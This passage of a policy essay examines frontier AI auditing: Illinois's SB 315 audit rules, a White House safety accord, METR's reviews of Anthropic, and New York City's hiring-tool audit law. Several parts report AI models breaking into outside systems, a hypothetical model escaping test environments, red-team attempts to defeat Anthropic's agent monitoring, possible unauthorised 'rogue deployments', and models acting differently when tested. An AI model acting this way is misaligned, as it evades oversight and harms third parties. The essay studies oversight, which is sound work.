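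The auditor's report must describe any material departure from these duties and the reasons for it. It must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for them have enough authority. The lead auditor signs the report, which lists the people who did the work, their conflicts of interest, their methods and the information they saw.

The audit does not cover incident reporting, which is in a different section of the law. A developer that failed to tell the state about an incident could still get a clean audit report, provided it had followed its own procedure for responding. Yet Illinois may accept compliance with a federal law in place of its own only if the federal law requires audits that cover incident reporting.

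Developers must give the auditor all "materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what they publish. The law does not mention access to the model. Records may be enough to show that a company ran the tests it promised. But an auditor who doubted a result and wanted to repeat the test would have to persuade the developer, or a court, that the model counts as necessary material.

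The independence rules ban a "financial interest" without defining it, so it is unclear whether an auditor could also sell the developer advice on its safety framework. The EU forbids its notified bodies from doing this. No public body accredits auditors or keeps a list of approved ones.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. It may remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must explain what kind of material it removed and why. The Attorney General can ask for the report, but the developer may redact that copy too. Legislators exempted full versions from freedom-of-information requests, so they must have expected that the state might sometimes hold them, but the law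 gives the Attorney General no express right to demand one.

A bad report leads to a fine only if the Attorney General sues and proves that the developer broke a duty, such as having the audit done, reporting an incident or following its own framework. The fine is at most $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation, while the maximum under the EU's AI Act is at least €15 million for a company of this size. The emergency management agency can separately charge a large developer $1,000 a day, or $365,000 over a year, for not filing a yearly disclosure statement.

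### What a clean report would show

Two hypothetical developers illustrate what an Illinois audit can establish. Each has a model that lets amateurs complete 60 per cent of a virus-planning exercise. The first developer's framework treats a model as dangerous at 80 per cent, so the developer releases its model without special safeguards. The second developer's framework sets the threshold at 40 per cent and promises a filter on biology questions and monitoring of suspicious accounts for any model above it. The second developer installs the filter on time but starts the monitoring three weeks after release.

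The auditor finds that the first company has substantially complied. The auditor reports a material deviation at the second company, which risks a fine of up to $1 million for breaking its own framework. Yet the second company's model is safer, because after three weeks it has both safeguards and the first company's model has neither.

A developer can therefore reduce its legal risk by promising less. Publication offers some protection, because outsiders can see that one company's threshold is twice another's, and a company that raises its threshold must explain why. But the auditor has no duty to say that a threshold of 80 per cent is too high. Brundage and colleagues warn that frontier auditing could become a "checkbox exercise" without high standards for the work.

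Checking whether a company keeps its commitments is still useful. According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), the New York Times reported on the day of the White House signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If a developer had committed in its framework to passing such warnings to the people who decide on releases, an auditor with access to internal records could discover that the warnings never reached them, or that executives ignored them.

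### Why the audits start in 2028

The Illinois law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits begin a year later, almost 18 months after Pritzker signed the law. It gives no reason for the audits' start date.

One possible reason is that the duty to have a framework also begins on 1 January 2028, so until then an auditor would have no Illinois framework to check. However, the Illinois definitions and thresholds closely follow California's, so mostly the same companies already have to publish frameworks there and would need little time to adapt them for Illinois.

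A developer that first crosses the revenue threshold after 2028 gets only 90 days to find an auditor, so legislators did not think that a company needs 18 months to do so. The difference of more than a year makes sense if they expected an auditing profession to develop in the meantime and later companies to benefit from it.

Yet the law doesn't make anyone responsible for building that profession. It requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but Brundage and colleagues found no generally accepted criteria detailed enough for frontier AI. Before 2028, the emergency management agency must set up a channel for incident reports, a confidential channel for summaries of internal risks, and a filing system for disclosure statements, all at the large developers' expense. None of these tasks involves writing audit criteria or vetting auditors. Unless private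 firms or the federal government do this work, the first auditors could face the same gaps in January 2028 as they would have in 2026.

The Illinois law does not specify how much an auditor should take on trust. Brundage and colleagues recommend the lowest of their four assurance levels as a baseline for all frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Under the law, one auditor could mostly read documents that the company selected while another interviewed staff and tested their claims, and both could report that the developer had substantially complied.

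The delay also gives Congress time to act. Pritzker told the Daily Herald that Congress and the president ought to pass similar legislation but that many of them are "captive to special interests". If Congress passed an audit law at least as strict, developers could choose to comply with it instead of the Illinois law, and breaking it would count as a violation in Illinois.

Congress could also delay the audits. If it revived the Great American AI Act in 2027, and the draft's three-year suspension of state AI laws covered SB 315, the first Illinois audit might not happen until 2030.

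Mary Edly-Allen, the law's sponsor in the state Senate, argued that safeguards should be in place "before a preventable catastrophe occurs", according to Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen’s landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*. A first audit in 2028 seems late for that aim, though the distant date may have made the bill easier to pass. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* describes the bill's sponsorship as broadly bipartisan.

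### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which has one page of commitments and one page of signatures. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* uses the accord's other title, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The White House has since listed xAI as SpaceX. Meta had not signed the EU's Code of Practice, and two companies that had, Microsoft and Amazon, did not sign the accord.

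The signatories agreed that companies training and deploying frontier models should have four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes:

1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training as well as after release. These cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should stop models from breaking into other systems.
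2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure the company acts on them.

The first layer covers more than the Illinois incident rules, because a model breaking into another company's system counts as a failure of control even if nobody gets hurt. Several signatories had such failures in mind. By September, Anthropic had reported four cases of its models getting into other companies' systems without authorisation, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents of their own.

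The accord imposes no legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. The signatories accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense.

Trump also planned a 10-person board to oversee AI safety (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). On 4 October he announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, *Trump unveils AI task force*, 2026). The task force adopted its charter in mid-October (Gold, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, 2026). It told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026).

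The accord set no dates, but the task force and the six companies agreed on some at a meeting on 3 December. Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The table shows them alongside the dates in the Illinois law.

| Date | White House accord | Illinois law |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Internal safety team formed, outside auditor hired, roadmap for technical controls announced | – |
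| 1 January 2027 | – | Law takes effect; large developers must have filed disclosure statements |
| 31 January 2027 | Minimum internal standards for the controls in place; companies "aim" to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance | – |
| 1 January 2028 | – | Duties to have a framework and hire an auditor begin |
| 1 January 2029 | – | State's first yearly report on incidents due |

The companies have four weeks from the December meeting, or about three months from the signing, to hire an auditor, but there is no deadline for finishing the audit. They have to hire the auditor a month before they need any minimum standards for the controls it will assess. A company could ask its new auditor to help write those standards, but the auditor would later be judging its own work.

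### How people received the accord

David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has been the industry's most prominent advocate of slowing frontier development. He signed the accord but told reporters that it was only "a start", Basu reports.

In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the accord a positive step in many ways. Londono thinks it could lead to a standard for industry self-regulation, but adds that other questions about governing frontier AI remain open. The best evidence for this view is how quickly the companies moved from general principles to commitments with set dates, while Congress has been debating several bills for months without passing one.

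Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, objects that the accord lets companies decide how much oversight they get and what it covers (Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*). The December deadlines do little to answer this objection, because they require each company to have "minimum internal standards", and six companies could meet the deadline with six different minimums.

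Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, saw a loophole in the audit commitment and asked who audits the auditors. Desai's firm, Schellman, sells accredited AI assurance and would gain if companies had to use accredited auditors. The question is still a good one, and Illinois has not answered it either.

### What 18 months and four weeks each buy

Suppose a signatory hires an auditor in December 2026, and in March 2027 the auditor finds that the company's models can escape its test environments. Under the accord, the auditor tells the board committee, which should make sure the company fixes the problem. This could prevent an incident, at least nine months before an Illinois auditor would have to start. But the accord has no penalty if the board does nothing, and none of its four layers requires the company to tell the public or the government.

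In March 2028, an Illinois auditor could report the same finding if the escapes showed that the company had broken a promise in its framework. The company would have to publish the report, perhaps with the details redacted, and the Attorney General could sue. If the company had promised nothing about test environments in its framework, the auditor might have no violation to report. An auditor under the accord assesses whether the controls work, which is more useful to know in this case.

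The Illinois law's main advantages are its fines, independence rules and duty to publish. Legislators wrote these into the law in 2026, and they could have taken effect without another 18 months of preparation. The wait is useful only if someone spends it developing audit criteria and training auditors. Under the accord, the companies can sign contracts within four weeks, but six developers will be competing for the same small supply of auditors, and a signed contract does not show how much an auditor will be allowed to see.

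The Illinois law sets no firm date for a finished audit either. From January 2028 a developer must "annually retain" an auditor and publish the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it, but the law does not limit how long the audit may take. If courts allowed a developer to hire its first auditor in December 2028, the public might not see a report until 2029. The maximum fine applies to a developer that fails to have an audit performed, so to impose it for a slow audit, the state would have to show that the delay amounted to such a failure.

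The two arrangements could help each other. Most of the signatories are probably large enough for the Illinois law to cover them, and a year of audits under the accord would give them and their auditors some practice. The Illinois law also bans materially false statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. That ban has no separate start date, so it takes effect with the law on 1 January 2027, before the state's audits begin. If a company falsely announced in spring 2027 that its new auditor had found its controls effective, Illinois could fine it for the statement, even though the accord has no penalties.

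The accord could also influence what Illinois auditors look for. The six companies agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. The Illinois law requires a developer's framework to describe how the developer takes account of "industry-consensus best practices", and it requires auditors to follow best practice in their own work. If no public body writes audit criteria before 2028, auditors may take them from the developers' meetings.

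## What one outside review takes: METR and Anthropic

In October and November 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, published three assessments of Anthropic. No law required them, and the first Illinois audits were more than a year away. The assessments show in fair detail the people, time and access needed to examine one frontier developer.

### Checking the company's own argument

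Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is 186 pages long and covers three dangers: misalignment (models acting on goals their developer did not intend), automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. On misalignment, the company argued that its models probably lacked strong abilities to act in secret, that the faults it already knew about would do little harm, and that severe hidden faults were very unlikely. It added that if such faults did exist, its safeguards were at least somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe.

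Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) checked this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part of the review, but redacted nothing.

Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophe from its models was low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, not on the company's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that their own methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence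 suggested.

A finding that depends on models' limited abilities goes out of date as models improve. The review appeared on 20 October, about three months after the date it covered. By then METR had tested a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, according to its *Updates*, a dated list of its work.

In May, METR had reached a similarly divided verdict on an earlier Anthropic report about the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would automate research. METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low, but said it would probably have disagreed on the report's evidence alone. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample and poorly framed questions, and had counted one missing answer as a no. METR based its conclusion on later evidence, including its own tests. An Illinois auditor would have no clear duty to report weak reasoning of this kind.

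### Eleven weeks on one question

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Faster research matters for safety because it leaves less time to prepare safeguards for each new ability.

METR's review of Anthropic took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The reviewers interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI inside the company. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that they did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

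After eleven weeks with internal data, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on tasks with clear instructions and answers. Its main evidence was that scores on an index combining many benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other plausible ways of analysing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models brought the estimate down to 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the speed-up.

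Access to the private report did let METR correct the public record. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was just under two, and it considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. A reviewer with only the public report could not have discovered how close the company was to a factor of 2.

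The size of the factor affects what Anthropic has to do under its safety policy, which sets an early-warning threshold for automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on the same day as the assessment, agrees that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Five days later, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build, not on what it had observed in current models.

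### Deep access and thin publication

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the November assessment, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that Anthropic had redacted material. METR also listed the kinds of evidence it could not discuss, such as estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

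The October reviewers read one document and could publish everything they wrote about it, while the November team saw much more but had to leave out most of the best evidence. Deeper access can make a review harder for outsiders to check, because the additional material is often what the company most wants to protect. In this case outsiders also could not interpret the evidence for themselves, although METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations.

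In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) had argued in September that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can. Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity. Published evidence would let companies learn from one another's safety work and let outside scientists join in. It would also show which evaluators are competent and which are too friendly to the companies they examine. Anthropic's redactions make that last judgement much harder.

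The company has a reasonable motive for secrecy, since a detailed account of how to speed up AI research could help its rivals do the same. One solution would be to give the full report to a public authority, but it is not clear that Illinois has done this.

### Working on the developer's terms

METR had better conditions than many testers. In July 2026, outside testers said they got days instead of weeks to run tests, struggled to cover their cost, shared rate-limited access, and depended on developers' goodwill.

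Goodwill mattered in METR's review of Anthropic too. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens (the units in which developers charge for use of their models). Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and improving its models' abilities, before METR had reached any conclusion on the subject. Bot Mutiny also reports that METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. An auditor with a legal right of access would not have to consider whether criticism might jeopardise its next assignment.

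On 15 October, two weeks before METR finished its review, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced better terms, giving a METR team "employee-like access". Its six members have company hardware, desks and nearly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto publication of the team's risk analysis but can still require some redactions, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes.

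More access will not solve every problem with testing, because models may behave differently when they recognise a test.

### How many people every developer would need

METR has published enough about its work to allow a rough estimate of the effort one outside review takes, measured in assessor-weeks. An assessor-week is one week of work by one qualified assessor.

| Work by METR in 2026 | People and time | Assessor-weeks |
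|---|---|---|
| Trying to defeat part of Anthropic's monitoring of its AI agents | 1 person, 3 weeks | 3 |
| The same kind of exercise at OpenAI, with Redwood Research | 2 people, 3 weeks | 6 |
| Measuring research acceleration at Anthropic | 2.5 full-time equivalents, 11 weeks | about 28 |
| Resident team at Anthropic | 6 people, continuing | about 270 a year |

The last row assumes that each person works full time for 45 weeks a year.

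If each of the three dangers in Anthropic's report needed 28 assessor-weeks a year, one developer would need 84 and six would need 504, about 11 people's work. If each of the six had a resident team as large as METR's at Anthropic, they would need 36 people in total. At the Institute for Progress's figure of $350,000 per person, that would cost $12.6 million a year. METR alone raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026.

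The estimate leaves out a lot, including computing costs, repeat tests of new models and the governance checks that Illinois requires. Even if the true number were three times as high, it would be about 110 people, and the EU's AI Office already has 72 in its compliance and safety teams. The number of assessors and the money therefore look manageable, so the main difficulty must be finding people who are both qualified and independent.

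METR has also examined four developers in a single exercise. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and concludes that the AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", meaning copies running without the company's permission, but could not have made them hard to shut down. METR expected making them hard to shut down to become easier within months, and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026. Assessing the companies together makes it easier to apply the same standard to all of them, but METR could assess them only because all four agreed to take part.

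### Who could do the work

Besides METR, Anthropic works with SecureBio, a nonprofit specialising in biological risks, and Accenture, a large consulting firm. It is in early discussions with several others, including Hugging Face. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, supplied one of the two people who tested OpenAI's monitoring. *Frontier AI Auditing* had contributors from Apollo Research and Transluce, which also evaluate frontier models, and from UL Solutions, a product-safety company. The British and American government institutes have tested frontier models too.

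There are fewer capable auditors than the list suggests because few of these organisations cover everything a full audit needs. A biology specialist may be unable to judge a company's network security, and a large consulting firm may have few staff who know how a frontier model might hide its abilities. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors could subcontract or form consortia to fill such gaps.

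The same few organisations also serve several clients at once. METR says it has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon on trial risk assessments. It also works with the British institute and gives technical help to the EU's AI Office. If two governments and five developers each plan to rely on METR, they will be relying on the same people.

A new firm also needs developers to trust it with unreleased models, so hiring a few engineers isn't enough to start. METR (2026) describes a six-level confidentiality system in which only the researchers directly involved know about a non-public model, and they refer to it by a code name. Even so, METR had two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed its publicly accessible systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. A new firm would need comparable protections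 before its first audit, because a developer would have good reason to turn it away without them.

### Why so few people qualify as independent

An assessor must be able to get the best performance out of a model, recognise when a test has gone wrong and understand how the developer trained the model. Developers need the same skills to build their next model, and they can pay far more for them than a nonprofit or a government office can. One member of METR's team for the November assessment, for example, had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR handled this openly, but on a team equal to two and a half full-time people, one conflict affects a large share of the work.

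*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would probably require METR to withdraw from assessing Anthropic. Gyges also says that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic could take away any authority METR has.

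The most convincing criticism concerns METR's authority, because Anthropic can end METR's access. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, but a bank can't remove its supervisors. The staffing problem looks easier to fix, given METR's funding.

The evidence on METR's independence is mixed. METR has repeatedly criticised Anthropic's reasoning and disclosed redactions, which a captive evaluator would probably not do. But it has also agreed each time that the risk was low, and outsiders can't check how far friendship or the need for access influenced that judgement. Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess. A ban on shareholding is easy to enforce, but it doesn't address friendships or future job offers.

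Brundage and colleagues would require cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors. The rule would make auditors more credible but shrink the pool of auditors in the short run. Someone who left a developer last month may know more about its weak points than anyone else available, but would have to wait before auditing it. People might also hesitate to become auditors if they then had to wait a year or two after leaving to take a much better-paid job at a developer.

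### Accreditation before there is much to accredit

Brundage and colleagues name four urgent tasks: setting high standards for audits, increasing the number of auditors without lowering quality, giving companies stronger reasons to accept audits, and developing the technology for the most demanding ones.

To increase the supply of auditors, they propose a tiered accreditation programme with separate endorsements for each specialty. A firm could then qualify in biological risks without also qualifying in cybersecurity, which would suit the specialists who exist today. They also want legal "safe harbours" to protect auditors and safety researchers who act in good faith and follow established good practice.

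Governments could give companies a reason to take part by requiring audits of the AI that governments buy, especially for health and defence. They could also decide whether insurers may exclude AI risks from their policies. If a company needed insurance and the insurer wanted an audit, demand for auditors would grow without a new audit law.

METR's work helps show what the paper's four assurance levels mean in practice. The October review relied on the company's own document, so it reached the lowest level at most. The second level requires more non-public information, less reliance on what the company says and a view of the whole company. The November assessment partly met the first two requirements but covered only one question. Neither could have ruled out deception, as the highest level requires. After its first review of an Anthropic risk report, in 2025, METR acknowledged that its methods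 would not withstand a developer trying to game them.

Cotra thinks people are talking about "verifying" and "auditing" before the science can support it. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control, and companies' claims about the danger are too vague for anyone to confirm or disprove. Cotra wants outside groups to investigate the open questions first, as scientists do, and develop shared standards from what they learn.

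This is a serious objection to accrediting auditors for loss-of-control risk in 2027, because an accreditor would have no agreed method to test them on. It applies much less to other parts of an audit. An auditor can already check whether a developer stores its model weights as it promised, reports its test results accurately or counts a missing survey answer as a no. Accreditation could be divided into specialties, starting with these checks and adding loss of control once the methods exist.

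### What automated testing can replace

Software can already do some of the repetitive work. Brundage and colleagues want automated monitoring of things that change quickly, such as how a model responds to users or whether someone has altered its settings. A program could run the same tests on every new version and call in human auditors if the results changed, which would help with certificates that go out of date within weeks. AI could also summarise records that are too sensitive for auditors to read directly.

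METR used most of its free tokens from Anthropic for data analysis, so AI probably helped such a small team get through so much material. But this also means that METR probably relied on Anthropic's models to study Anthropic. The company's risk report also includes a review by its own model, Claude, of its misalignment assessment. Such a review may catch mistakes, but it isn't independent. An auditor could reduce the problem by repeating important analyses with another developer's model.

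Automation is less useful when the test itself is in doubt. METR found that Anthropic's benchmarks were increasingly saturated, meaning that models score too close to the maximum for the results to distinguish them well. Somebody has to design harder benchmarks, because running saturated ones more often doesn't help. Software also can't make a company hand over a document, or reassure an employee who is afraid to tell an interviewer about a problem. When the evidence has several plausible interpretations, as in November, a named person still has to choose one and defend it to the developer.

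## New York City's audit law for hiring software

New York City has required AI audits of some employers since July 2023, while Illinois will not have its first until 2028. The city's Local Law 144 covers software that helps decide whom to hire or promote. The audits have produced more than three years of evidence on how companies, auditors and a regulator behave under an AI audit law, though they offer no guidance on testing for catastrophic risk because they test for racial and sex discrimination. The law could also reach far more companies than any frontier law, because it applies to any private employer in the city that uses such software in certain ways.

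### What employers must do

An employer may use a covered tool only if an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results on the jobs pages of its website and give candidates at least ten business days' notice before using the tool.

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law and wrote the detailed rules. DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) disqualifies an auditor who has helped develop, distribute or use the tool. During the audit, the auditor also may not work for the employer or the software's vendor, or have a significant financial interest in either. The definition of an independent auditor requires no professional qualifications.

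Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) puts the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year, assuming one violation a day. The law does not specify whether a violation means one tool, one job advertisement or one applicant, so the real maximum could be higher.

### How auditors measure bias

Most of the required audit is arithmetic. For each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two, the auditor calculates the share of applicants the tool moves forward. The auditor then divides that share by the highest group's share to get the "impact ratio".

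*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a hundred men and a hundred women apply for a job, and the tool advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women. The women's impact ratio is their selection rate divided by the men's, or 0.4 divided by 0.5, which is 0.8. If a tool gives scores instead of picking candidates, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median.

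Federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a selection method puts a group at a disadvantage, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. In one of the department's worked examples, a tool scores applicants for "culture fit". Three quarters of the Hispanic men score above the median, compared with a quarter of the Asian women, so the women's ratio is 0.33. An employer could post that result and keep using the tool without breaking Local Law 144, though it might break other discrimination laws.

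The ratio can also be misleading when applicants do not state their race or sex. Suppose another 25 people in the first example did not state their sex. The auditor reports their number but leaves them out of the calculation, so the ratio is still 0.8. If all 25 were women and the tool rejected them, the true ratio would be 0.64. If it advanced them instead, women would have done slightly better than men.

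Gerchick and colleagues found that 83 per cent of audits lacked race or sex data for some applicants. For audits that reported how many applicants this affected, they calculated how low each ratio could be. In the worst case, where all the applicants with missing data belonged to one group, 70 per cent of the ratios could have been below 0.8. If those applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the others, the figure was 28 per cent.

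### From adoption to the first audits

New York adopted the law in late 2021, and DCWP published its first draft rules in September 2022. After a public hearing it issued a second draft in December, held another hearing in January 2023 and adopted the final rules in April. It postponed the start of the law twice, finally to 5 July 2023. Set-up therefore took about a year and a half, close to the time between the signing of the Illinois law and its first audits.

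The department could take its basic formula from federal guidelines on hiring tests. It changed the definition of a covered tool, the independence rules and the data auditors may use between drafts. A shortage of auditors does not seem to have caused delays, because Wright and colleagues found 19 audit reports within a month of the start, 14 from employers and 5 from software vendors.

### A search of 391 employers

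In October and November 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students look for audits as a job seeker might. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each of 391 employers, searching the employer's website and its profiles on two job sites. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice.

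The sample came largely from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it may not represent shops or restaurants. The study probably also missed some notices, because employers may send them by email or post and the students did not apply for any jobs.

The researchers then contacted the employers, and 26 replied. Of these, 23 said the law did not apply to them, and two sent audits the students had missed. One company said it used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York, so the law had changed its behaviour without producing an audit.

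### Why a missing audit proves nothing

Wright and colleagues found no audit for about 95 per cent of the employers, but they do not accuse those employers of breaking the law. Whether an employer needs an audit depends on how it uses its software, which outsiders cannot see. The department's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones.

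Two companies can use the same program to score job applicants, yet the law may require only one of them to have an audit. If the first gives the score 40 per cent of the weight in its decisions, and the interview and references 30 per cent each, it needs an audit because the score counts for more than any other factor. If the second gives the score and the interview 40 per cent each, it needs no audit unless it uses the score to overrule other evidence. Someone who found no audit on the second company's website could not tell whether it was exempt or breaking the law.

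Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". An employer with no posted audit may have no such tool, consider itself exempt, still be looking for an auditor, or have an audit it would rather not publish. The law provides no formal way to challenge an employer's decision that it is exempt, and the city keeps no public register of audits.

An employer can post an audit without accepting that the law applies. PwC's *Independent Bias Audit* (2026) gives the results of an audit completed in May 2026, but the company reserves the right to argue that its tool falls outside the law.

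Wright and colleagues would extend the law to any system that uses applicants' data to score or rank them, however the employer uses it. The revenue and computing thresholds in Illinois are already closer to this approach, since neither depends on how a developer says it uses its model.

### The market for audits

By November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues had collected 44 reports covering 116 audits by 11 auditors. Three firms, Holistic AI, DCI Consulting Group and BABL AI, produced more than half of the reports. The market for these audits was easier to build than one for frontier AI audits, because an auditor can calculate the required ratios from a table of applicants and results without examining the software.

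Some of the audits were poor. An employer that lacks enough real data may use test data instead, and some audits relied on applicant scores from a random number generator. Random scores will tend to show equal treatment however the tool treats real people. Audits also weren't always repeated each year. Gerchick and colleagues found a 2024 follow-up for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, though some employers may have stopped using the tools.

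Employers also have a reason to hide bad results. A published ratio below 0.8 could help a federal regulator or a rejected applicant's lawyer, while an employer that doesn't publish it faces no penalty if nobody checks. Several auditors told researchers that clients had paid for audits of covered tools and then declined to post the results.

Only nine of the 386 ratios in the reports that Wright and colleagues studied were below 0.8. This could mean that employers hid unfavourable audits or that the tools treated groups fairly. In the larger collection that Gerchick and colleagues analysed, 53 per cent of audits had at least one ratio below 0.8, so some employers do publish unflattering results.

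The law created paying customers for auditors even though the city hardly enforced it. Gerchick and colleagues, writing in June 2025, knew of no enforcement action by the department. The number of auditors or published audits is therefore a poor measure of whether the law is working, and it would be equally poor for a frontier AI law. Frontier regulators should find it easier to work out which companies owe an audit, because so few could be covered.

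### The Comptroller's audit

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025. The Comptroller's staff interviewed city officials, read the department's procedures, tested its complaint system and repeated some of its checks on companies. They concluded that enforcement was "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

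The department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems. According to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, these concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and how companies posted the results.

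The 17 possible violations are unproven, and one company could account for several. Still, the department had little chance of finding them because its staff had not used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, which had agreed to help.

The 32 companies were also unusually law-abiding. They came from lists that Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled of employers with published audits. A company that had ignored the law and posted no audit would not have been on either list.

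### Waiting for complaints

The department relied mainly on complaints to find other violations, and it received very few. Rejected applicants often do not know that software scored their applications, so they may not know they have anything to complain about. When an employer illegally sends no notice, they lose their best chance of finding out. Applicants also have little to gain from complaining, because they cannot sue under the law.

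People who tried to complain might not have got through. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to 311, the city's hotline, 75 per cent of the calls never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law.

The department could instead inspect employers at random or target likely offenders, as officials did with factories in an experiment in Gujarat, India. Wright and colleagues write that the law doesn't let the department investigate proactively, but Timko and Schmidt report that it does and that the department rarely uses this power. Even without that power, its staff could have searched company websites, as the Cornell students did.

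### The department's reply and the new commissioner

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied mainly on complaints because its resources were limited. The first point is weak because much of the evidence would have had to come through a hotline that misdirected most of the test calls.

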